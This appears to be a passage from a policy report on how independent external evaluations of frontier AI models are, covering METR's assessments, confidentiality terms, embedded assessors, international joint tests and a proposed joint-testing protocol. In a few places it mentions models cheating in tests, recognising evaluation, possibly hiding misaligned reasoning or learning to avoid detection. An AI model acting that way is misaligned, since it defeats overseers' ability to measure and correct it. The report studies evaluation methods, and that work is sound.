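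The long-term trend doesn't come from OpenAI's tests of Sol, so errors in those tests can't affect it. But it shows only what a typical new model would be like, and testing is partly meant to find models that depart from the trend. Of the two sources METR named, only OpenAI's scores were about Sol itself. If those scores were too low, perhaps because of weak elicitation, both OpenAI and METR would have underestimated the model.

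METR's agreement is therefore only partly independent. METR itself examined the model's behaviour, chose how to weigh the evidence and published an unfavourable finding about cheating. But it did not measure the model's ability at AI research well enough to confirm OpenAI's scores. Sol's weak results in the cyber tests by UK AISI and Irregular offer only limited outside support, because cyber attack and AI research are different skills.

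### How much a second verdict adds

A simple model shows why shared evidence matters. Suppose that a developer and an outside evaluator each wrongly clear a dangerous model with probability p, and that their errors have correlation r. The probability that both clear it is

P(both wrong) = p² + r·p(1−p)

If a developer and an outside evaluator each have a 10% chance of clearing a dangerous model, and their errors are independent, both will clear it 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5%. If they always make the same mistakes, it is 10%, the same as with one evaluator, so the second verdict adds no information.

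Suppose, for example, that one model in five is dangerous and that every safe model passes. After the developer clears a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 20% to 2.4%. If a second evaluator whose errors are independent of the developer's also clears the model, the chance falls to about 0.25%. If the two evaluators' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to about 1.4%.

A single verdict is not enough to estimate r. But METR's reports contain enough detail for readers to partly work out which mistakes by the developer would also have misled the outside evaluator.

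### Shared tasks, scaffolds and assurances

When a developer and an outside evaluator use the same tasks, their scores are easier to compare, but both miss whatever the tasks don't test. This is less of a problem when the tasks come from the outside evaluator, as when Anthropic used METR's suite, than when the developer chose them because its model does well on them.

A developer's scaffold can also mislead an outside evaluator. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up its Codex scaffold for the test of Sol. Such help can prevent configuration errors, and GPT models often do better in Codex than in other scaffolds. But in METR's preliminary runs, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did considerably worse in Codex than in METR's own scaffold. If METR had accepted Codex as the best available set-up, it would have reported a much shorter time horizon for that model.

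Assurances are harder to check. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied on several statements from OpenAI that it had not verified, including these:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities in the model.
- OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool that it knew would drastically improve performance.
- OpenAI had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
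- OpenAI knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results.

METR needed such statements because a test can't easily show that a better technique exists elsewhere. But if OpenAI was honestly mistaken about elicitation, its own score and METR's would both have been too low in the same way. The last assurance also makes the agreement partly circular, since METR's confidence in its result depended on OpenAI finding the result plausible.

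Time pressure makes outside evaluators more dependent on the developer's assurances. METR received early checkpoints on 4 and 7 November 2025. OpenAI told METR on 11 November that the second was final, but said the next day that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. An evaluator with two days to repeat its main tests has little chance to check the developer's assurances as well.

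Outsiders sometimes review a developer's tests without repeating them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an outside review of the company's tests of how dangerous its open-weight gpt-oss models could become after harmful fine-tuning. Few organisations outside the major developers could run such experiments. OpenAI changed its method on the reviewers' advice. But reviewers can find a method sound without confirming the measurements, and OpenAI distinguishes this kind of review from independent evaluation.

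METR's review of Anthropic's arguments about misalignment was similar. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. They could find gaps in the reasoning, but they had no separate data to check the reported facts against.

### Confidentiality and selective publication

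Outside evaluators often need unreleased models and confidential information, so developers ask them to sign non-disclosure agreements. The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published require evaluators to get written approval before publishing research. OpenAI's definition of confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models and any work produced with them. Another excerpt waives the approval requirement for results obtained with versions that OpenAI has made generally available. An evaluator with that exemption could repeat a test after release and publish the new results without approval, but they may not match the original results if the released version behaves differently from the one first tested.

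A developer's right to approve publications can bias the public record even if every published result is correct. Suppose that 70% of outside tests favour the developer, and that it approves publication of all of these but only half of the others. Favourable results would then make up 82% of those published (0.7 / 0.85). Readers would see more agreement than exists, and could not detect the bias from any single report.

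METR discloses that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not approve its conclusions about risk. METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR tells readers not to treat the work as robust formal oversight.

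The known redactions are consistent with this account. METR's Sato listed what METR had removed from an earlier report on GPT-5: details of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. According to Sato, none of this affected METR's conclusions. OpenAI describes its review slightly more broadly, as a check of confidentiality and factual accuracy. A developer and an evaluator may disagree about what counts as a factual error.

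Payment from developers can also weaken evaluators' independence. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, sometimes with free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the result. Some assessors decline. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts model access and tokens from companies. An evaluator that refuses money can still depend on a developer's goodwill, because it needs access to test the next unreleased model.

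Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They recommend disclosure of financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of just checking the developer's. Several contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. But most of the proposed safeguards would also restrict auditors.

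### Embedded assessors

In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, and is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analysis, but according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic did have the right to veto METR's earlier review of misalignment risks, but it didn't veto the review or redact any of it.

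OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms differ between evaluators:

| Evaluator and developer | Work and access | What the developer can keep out of public reports | What the evaluator can disclose about the limits |
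|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with access to internal tools | Non-public information, by redaction | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying training, evaluations and internal use | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions, and which questions it couldn't assess |
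| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal evaluations | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions |
| METR at OpenAI | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | – | – |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings | – | – |

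Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain its conditions and limitations essential. Apollo can publish what OpenAI's employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The restriction on publishing protects readers from rumours, but it also makes a finding harder to publish when the only evidence is an employee's account.

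Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises the complete, unredacted results to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee could therefore act on a finding that the public can't see. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. OpenAI must approve the staff that Transluce sends. It pays for computing but not for the staff's work.

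These terms fall short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive, and Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but makes the same criticism. He also compares Goodfire's role to contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire.

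The OpenAI pilots focus on alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They will probably show more about how OpenAI reaches its conclusions, but they are not designed to produce a second set of scores for dangerous capabilities. Separate testing would still be needed to find out whether another evaluator gets the same results in tests of cyber attack or biology capabilities.

### Whether deeper access improves outside tests

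Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for giving outside evaluators deeper access. Evaluators have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release, but a model could cause harm earlier, while the developer is using it internally. Some risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can measure by testing the model alone. A third problem is that models may recognise when they are being tested. Apollo, which is itself becoming an embedded evaluator, argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught a recent incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

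METR reached a similar conclusion from its test of Sol. It found the model's overt misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had detected and reported it and would probably also notice more serious problems. If a later model misbehaved less, it might be safer, or it might have learned to avoid detection. METR argues that an evaluator can't tell which is true without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

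METR's work at Anthropic is the best evidence so far that internal access can reveal something useful. METR had to read the private risk report to discover that Anthropic was less certain internally than its public wording suggested. An outsider with only the released models could have measured their abilities, but could not have compared Anthropic's private and public statements.

The same assessment also shows how insiders and outsiders could make the same mistake. METR relied on benchmark scores, training metrics and interviews that Anthropic supplied, and it neither requested nor received access to test the unreleased models itself. If Anthropic's scores were wrong, METR's estimate would probably be wrong in the same direction. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but this agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be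 if the two had not drawn on much of the same evidence.

Assessments that rely on secret data are also harder for readers to check. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions, which covered most of the key evidence, had this effect. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except what it explicitly notes. The two assessments asked different questions, but comparing them suggests that when evaluators see more evidence, the public may see a smaller share of it.

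Extending the earlier calculation shows when deeper access is worth this cost. Let the developer and the outsider miss dangerous models with probabilities p1 and p2. Then

P(both wrong) = p1·p2 + r·sqrt(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

Suppose the developer misses 10% of dangerous models. An outsider with little access misses 20%, but its errors are independent of the developer's, so both miss 2% of dangerous models. With deep access, the outsider misses only 8%, but if the correlation between their errors rises to 0.5, both miss about 4.9%. Deep access would therefore make the outsider's conclusions more reliable on their own, but a weaker check on the developer unless the correlation stayed below about 0.15.

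Deeper access doesn't have to make an outside evaluator's conclusions more correlated with the developer's. An embedded evaluator can look for the developer's mistakes, rerun its tests and speak to staff who disagree with the official view. Brundage and colleagues define higher levels of assurance as those where the auditor sees more and takes less on trust. They consider the two highest levels infeasible for now, including the top one, at which an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

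EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, believes expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. She has an interest in the subject because Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work. Still, repeatable tests would address the main weakness of embedded assessments. A developer could let one evaluator work inside the company and give a second only the same checkpoint. If the second evaluator used its own tasks and recorded its verdict before seeing anyone else's scores, any agreement would be much harder to attribute to shared evidence.

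## Running one test in several institutes

Since 2024, government institutes have run joint tests through an international network. The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists its ten members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Members ran the tests to improve their methods rather than to judge whether a model was dangerous, so they mostly used open-weight models and public tasks.

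| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, and questions in 14 languages (US only) |
| February 2025, languages | Singapore; Japan and Australia each reran one language | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| February 2025, cyber | UK | Mistral Large | Cybench and a French cyber benchmark |
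| July 2025, data leaks and fraud | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations | Two anonymised models | 156 agent tasks in each of nine languages |
| July 2025, cyber | UK, EU AI Office and Australia | Two anonymised open models | Cybench and Intercode |
| January 2026, data leaks | Singapore and South Korea | Three agents | 12 routine office and web tasks |

### The pilot of 2024

In the first exercise, three institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives these scores:

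| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, before debugging | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| GSM8K, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| SQuAD2.0 | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, yet their first scores differed by up to 6.5 points. They shared their code and output logs, read transcripts together, and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and in the token limits they had set for the reasoning. Correcting this raised Singapore's score and cut the largest gap to 1.6 points. Singapore's institute discovered its problem only because the other scores were higher.

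The remaining gap between the UK and the US may be real. If the published margins of 0.6 and 0.5 points are standard errors, the gap is about two standard errors, even before accounting for both institutes using the same questions. The worked examples could explain the gap, since the US and Singapore used the same ones and the UK apparently used others.

The institutes varied their prompts for SQuAD2.0 on purpose. The US asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time optimising detailed instructions, while the UK gave basic instructions and no examples. The US score was 9.4 points higher than the UK's, but the comparison can't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the instructions. Singapore also gave basic instructions but added four examples, and its score was 4.2 points higher than the UK's.

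The pilot is the network's clearest comparison between institutes, because three of them ran the same model on the same questions with their own staff and published separate scores. Its tasks were also the least related to dangerous capabilities. Llama 3.1 answered nearly all the mathematics questions correctly, which left little room for scores to differ. An agent test gives institutes many more choices that could make their results differ.

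### The exercises of 2025

After the pilot, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on its cyber prompts before testing began. The network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time and made the results easier to review. Agreeing on the prompts also removed one of the differences that a reproducibility test is meant to measure. The UK then ran all the cyber tests, with ten attempts per task and a limit of 100 messages, so the results can't be used to tell whether another institute would have got the same scores.

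The language tests were also centralised. Singapore ran both models in all ten languages, and institutes with native speakers checked the answers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a paper on who controls such projects, reports that Singapore built the grading tools and led the analysis, while Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers with no recorded access to the models. Kenya's staff could therefore check the grading but not the runs. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups, but the main findings concern languages and graders, not how closely the reruns matched.

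*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) includes 400 Japanese answers from each of two models, graded by both people and a language model. People found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model, and the language-model grader caught 41 of them. For the second model, it caught 11 of 30. An institute that relied on the language-model grader would have reported unacceptable rates of 10% and 3%, while one that used people would have reported 20% and 8%. The people could see the automated grades, so the disagreement might have been even larger if they had graded independently.

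Human graders disagreed too. A model gave similar answers in English and French when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, but only the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

In July 2025 the network moved on to testing agents. Singapore again ran the main tests of data leaks and fraud, and this time it left the automated marks off the human graders' sheets. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report that one model grader disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The institutes' summary figures also differ, with Canada's giving a pass rate of 57% and France's 60% for what appear to be the same English runs of one agent.

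The cyber part of that exercise came closest to a shared test of a dangerous capability. UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia ran a baseline on Cybench and Intercode, a set of 79 easier capture-the-flag challenges. They fixed the temperature (how random a model's output is) at 0.7, the number of attempts at ten and the token budget at 2.5 million. Each institute then changed different settings.

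Comparing the three baselines could have measured reproducibility, but the institutes used them to check that their set-ups were consistent. Seah and colleagues report results by model, benchmark and setting, not by institute, and their main statistical model has no term for the institute. Readers therefore can't see how closely the baselines matched.

Most changes in settings had little effect. Doubling the budget to 5 million tokens added almost no successes, and neither changing the prompt nor removing a tool had a significant effect overall. The models were weak by current standards, succeeding in only about one in ten Cybench attempts, so the result is poor evidence about models that can make use of larger budgets.

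On Intercode, agents that lost their Python tool usually found a way round it, but token use rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. With a much lower token budget, the same missing tool could have caused many failures. The effects of scaffolds and token budgets can therefore depend on each other, so testing each one separately isn't enough.

Because the institutes used the same tasks, they were exposed to the same faults in them. One Intercode prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", and this caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Signs of faults in the test environment appeared in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's.

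The write-up's list of key findings mistakenly names Model F as the model that did worse at higher temperatures, but the analysis found this for Model E. In the detailed results, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. UK AISI's summary, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the mistake, which matters to anyone choosing settings.

Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a later test by Singapore and South Korea of whether agents could complete everyday work without leaking sensitive data. The two countries aligned the agent's main features but used separate testing environments, which is closer to a true reproduction than having one institute run everything. The tasks, such as employee onboarding, measured careless handling of data rather than the ability to cause serious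 harm. None of the network's exercises tested biology or automated AI research.

### What the network agreed and left open in 2026

In its February 2026 statement, the network listed eight points of consensus. Evaluators should:

- define the aim of a test before running it
- describe their methods so that others can repeat the work
- match their elicitation to the aim, whether that is best-case or everyday performance
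- check the quality of results, for example by analysing transcripts
- report each test separately
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists
- support validity with uncertainty estimates and realistic scaffolds
- consider different languages and cultures

NIST called this a preliminary consensus. It would not settle many disputes, because two institutes could follow all eight points and still choose different scaffolds, budgets and graders.

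The network left five questions open: whether a test needs to explain explicitly how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to prioritise when resources are limited, what to share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone.

By July, individual members had published papers on three of these questions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible while withholding sensitive material such as datasets on biological or cyber threats. France's institute advised evaluators to begin with the decision the test will inform and to run lightweight tests first. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems.

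The July statement accompanied the network's first joint guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its most useful rule for comparing institutes is that scoring should always be comparable, so institutes should use the same definition of success. They may use different prompts, settings and scaffolds if the aim is to find a model's best performance.

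The guidance covers only automated tests of language models. It leaves agent tests, safeguard tests and studies with human participants to other documents, and it doesn't cover how to interpret results. It therefore excludes most of the tests that matter for dangerous capabilities, and the question of whether two results agree. The network plans to work on agents next.

Some of the advice also needs adapting for small test suites. As a rule of thumb, the guidance suggests using 70% to 80% of the items to tune prompts and settings and keeping the rest for the final test. With 40 cyber tasks, that would leave 8 to 12, and a success rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points. Institutes with few tasks should instead tune on a separate practice set and keep the whole suite for the final test.

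Another recommendation is to check early results against the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This can catch a faulty installation. But if institutes look for mistakes only when their scores differ from the developer's, they will miss errors that bring the scores closer together, and their results will move towards the developer's. They should read a sample of transcripts whether or not the score looks right.

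### A design that could measure agreement

The exercises so far supply most of the parts of a better test, but none combined them. A joint test of one model could work like this:

1. The developer freezes one checkpoint and gives every institute the same reasoning setting, safeguards and hosting.
2. Before they get access, the institutes agree on the claim they are testing, the equivalence margin, and the rules for refusals, cheating and broken tasks.
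3. Each institute runs the same shared tasks several times in every agreed combination of scaffold and budget.
4. Each institute also runs its private tasks in the set-up it would normally choose.
5. Each institute grades its own runs and lodges its scores, intervals and verdict with a third party.
6. The institutes exchange transcripts and grade a sample of each other's runs without seeing the original marks.
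7. They compare results, look for the causes of any differences, and publish both the original and the corrected scores.

The shared tasks measure reproducibility, and the private ones show whether the conclusion still holds when the tasks change. Scores on different private tasks aren't directly comparable, so each institute should also run two or three older models on its private tasks. The group can then compare rankings. If every institute ranks the new model above the same older ones, that is a useful point of agreement, and they can reach it without revealing their private tasks.

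Repeated runs show how much of a difference between results is due to chance. In the July 2025 exercise, about half of the Intercode tasks had both successes and failures over ten attempts (49% for one model and 57% for the other), so a single run could have been misleading. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts is a reasonable default for estimating a success rate. An institute needs many more to show that a model can't do a task.

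Recording verdicts early preserves the disagreement that the test is meant to measure. The pilot published both Singapore's original GSM8K score and the corrected one. If it had published only the corrected score, readers would have seen a spread of 1.6 points and would not have known that three competent institutes initially differed by 6.5 points.

### Separating the scaffold from the budget

Suppose that one institute tests a model in scaffold A with 2 million tokens per attempt and reports 20%. Another uses scaffold B with 50 million tokens and reports 50%. To explain the 30-point gap, they run the two missing combinations:

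| | 2 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold A | 20% | 42% |
| Scaffold B | 24% | 50% |

Raising the budget first adds 22 points (from 20% to 42%), and changing the scaffold then adds 8 (to 50%). Changing the scaffold first adds 4 points (from 20% to 24%), and raising the budget then adds 26. Budget therefore explains 22 to 26 points of the 30-point gap, and the scaffold explains 4 to 8, depending on which is changed first.

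The range comes from an interaction, which is the extra gain from making both changes together:

interaction = 50 − 42 − 24 + 20 = 4 points

The larger budget alone adds 22 points, and the better scaffold alone adds 4. Another 4 points appear only when the model has both, perhaps because scaffold B manages long runs better. Those points can't be credited to one change over the other, so the institutes should report a range for each (22 to 26 points for the budget and 4 to 8 for the scaffold) instead of choosing one order in which to add the two changes.

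The two original results could not have revealed any of this, because they fit very different explanations equally well:

| Possible explanation | A, 2 million | A, 50 million | B, 2 million | B, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly budget, as above | 20% | 42% | 24% | 50% |
| Only budget | 20% | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| Only scaffold | 20% | 20% | 50% | 50% |

The first and last columns are the same in every row, so only the middle columns can show which row is true. More tasks would make the 20% and the 50% more precise but would not help distinguish between the rows.

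The second institute can get one of the missing results by recalculating its score at 2 million tokens from its existing records. This should give about 24%, which it can check with a few real runs. The other missing result needs new runs with scaffold A.

Both institutes should run both scaffolds so that they can separate the scaffold's effect from the institute's. Suppose both run scaffold A with a budget of 50 million tokens and get 42% and 45%. The 3-point difference can't come from the scaffold or the budget, so it reflects chance and any other differences between the institutes.

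The number of tasks limits how precisely the institutes can separate the effects of budget and scaffold on the gap. Suppose they use 100 tasks with one attempt each. With scaffold A, the model solves 22 more tasks on the larger budget and still solves every task it solved on the smaller one, so the 95% interval for the budget's effect runs from about 14 to 30 points. At 2 million tokens, suppose the model solves 12 tasks only with scaffold B and 8 only with scaffold A. Switching from A to B then adds 4 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −5 to 13. The institutes could conclude that the budget affected the score, but not that the scaffold did.

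To analyze the full set of results, the institutes could use the kind of statistical model in NIST's AI 800-3, which NIST says separates the sources of variation and estimates each item's difficulty. The model would need terms for the institute and for the interaction between scaffold and budget.

### Grading each other's transcripts

Exchanging transcripts separates differences in running a test from differences in marking it. Suppose two institutes mark their own runs and report 40% and 49%. They then mark each other's:

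| | Marked by institute 1 | Marked by institute 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs from institute 1 | 40% | 46% |
| Runs from institute 2 | 43% | 49% |

Institute 2 gives scores 6 points higher regardless of who ran the test, and its own runs score 3 points higher regardless of who grades them. Grading therefore accounts for two thirds of the 9-point gap, and the institutes can fix that part by agreeing on a stricter definition of success. They should exchange failed runs as well as successful ones.

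This step matters most in biology, where repeating a trial costs much more than grading the same written plans twice. Two institutes could each have their experts grade the same set of plans and compare the grades before either recruits participants.

### A minimum report

A reader can't check agreement if the reports leave out the settings that might explain a difference. STREAM sets out what to report for chemical and biological benchmarks, and NIST's AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks more generally. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a draft until 31 March 2026, and the network's guidance builds on that draft. Together with the problems found in the joint exercises, they suggest this minimum for a joint test:

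| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
| Aim | The claim under test, the decision it informs, the capability threshold and the equivalence margin |
| Model | Checkpoint, host, reasoning setting, safeguards and dates of access |
| Tasks | Number, version, known faults, which ones were shared, and at least one example or a harmless substitute |
| Elicitation | Scaffold and code version, prompts, tools, what the institute tried and rejected, and which tasks it used for tuning |
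| Budget | Token cap, number of attempts, what ended the failed runs, and the success rate at several budgets |
| Grading | Definition of success, who or what graded, agreement with human experts, and the treatment of refusals and cheating |
| Results | Successes and attempts for each task, with intervals for the totals and a human or model baseline |
| Verdict | The conclusion before the exchange, the conclusion after it, and the reason for any change |

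The results for each task are the most valuable item, since task-by-task comparisons depend on them. The network also advises evaluators to keep full logs of the model's and the grader's outputs. Nobody could have found the causes of the gap on GSM8K without such logs.

### Cost, secrecy and short access

The computing for most of this test is affordable. With 100 shared tasks, five attempts, two scaffolds and two institutes, the test needs 2,000 attempts, each with a budget of 50 million tokens. UK AISI reported an average cost of $10 for such attempts, so the total would be about $20,000, though newer models may cost more. The institutes can calculate most of the lower-budget results from the same records.

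Staff time is harder to find. In the July 2025 exercise, there was time to test only two variations of the prompts and two of the tools, even though three institutes shared the runs and others helped with the analysis. Institutes could save work by reusing the same tasks and scaffolds for each new model, replacing tasks as they become too easy or leak into training data.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. An institute that can't share its tasks even with an ally could run the ally's scaffold on them and return only pass or fail results, with each task identified by a code name. Transcripts can be as dangerous as the tasks, so institutes may have to exchange them only for less sensitive tasks or only between staff with the right security clearance. The developer may also object to sharing outputs from an unreleased model, so the institutes need its permission in advance.

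Access before release is usually too short for all seven steps. US AISI and UK AISI had only a limited period with o1, according to NIST. A developer may also replace the checkpoint during testing. The institutes could rehearse on an older model and, before release, run only a small shared core of perhaps 20 tasks with one scaffold and one large budget. The developer would then keep the same checkpoint available for a few months so that the institutes could finish the rest.

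The later results would arrive too late for the release decision, but they would show how far to trust the next quick test. Access is not a problem with an open-weight model, since each institute can keep its own copy of the weights for as long as it needs. UK AISI and CAISI could start with Kimi K3, which they have already assessed together. Each would run the same tasks and publish its own scores.
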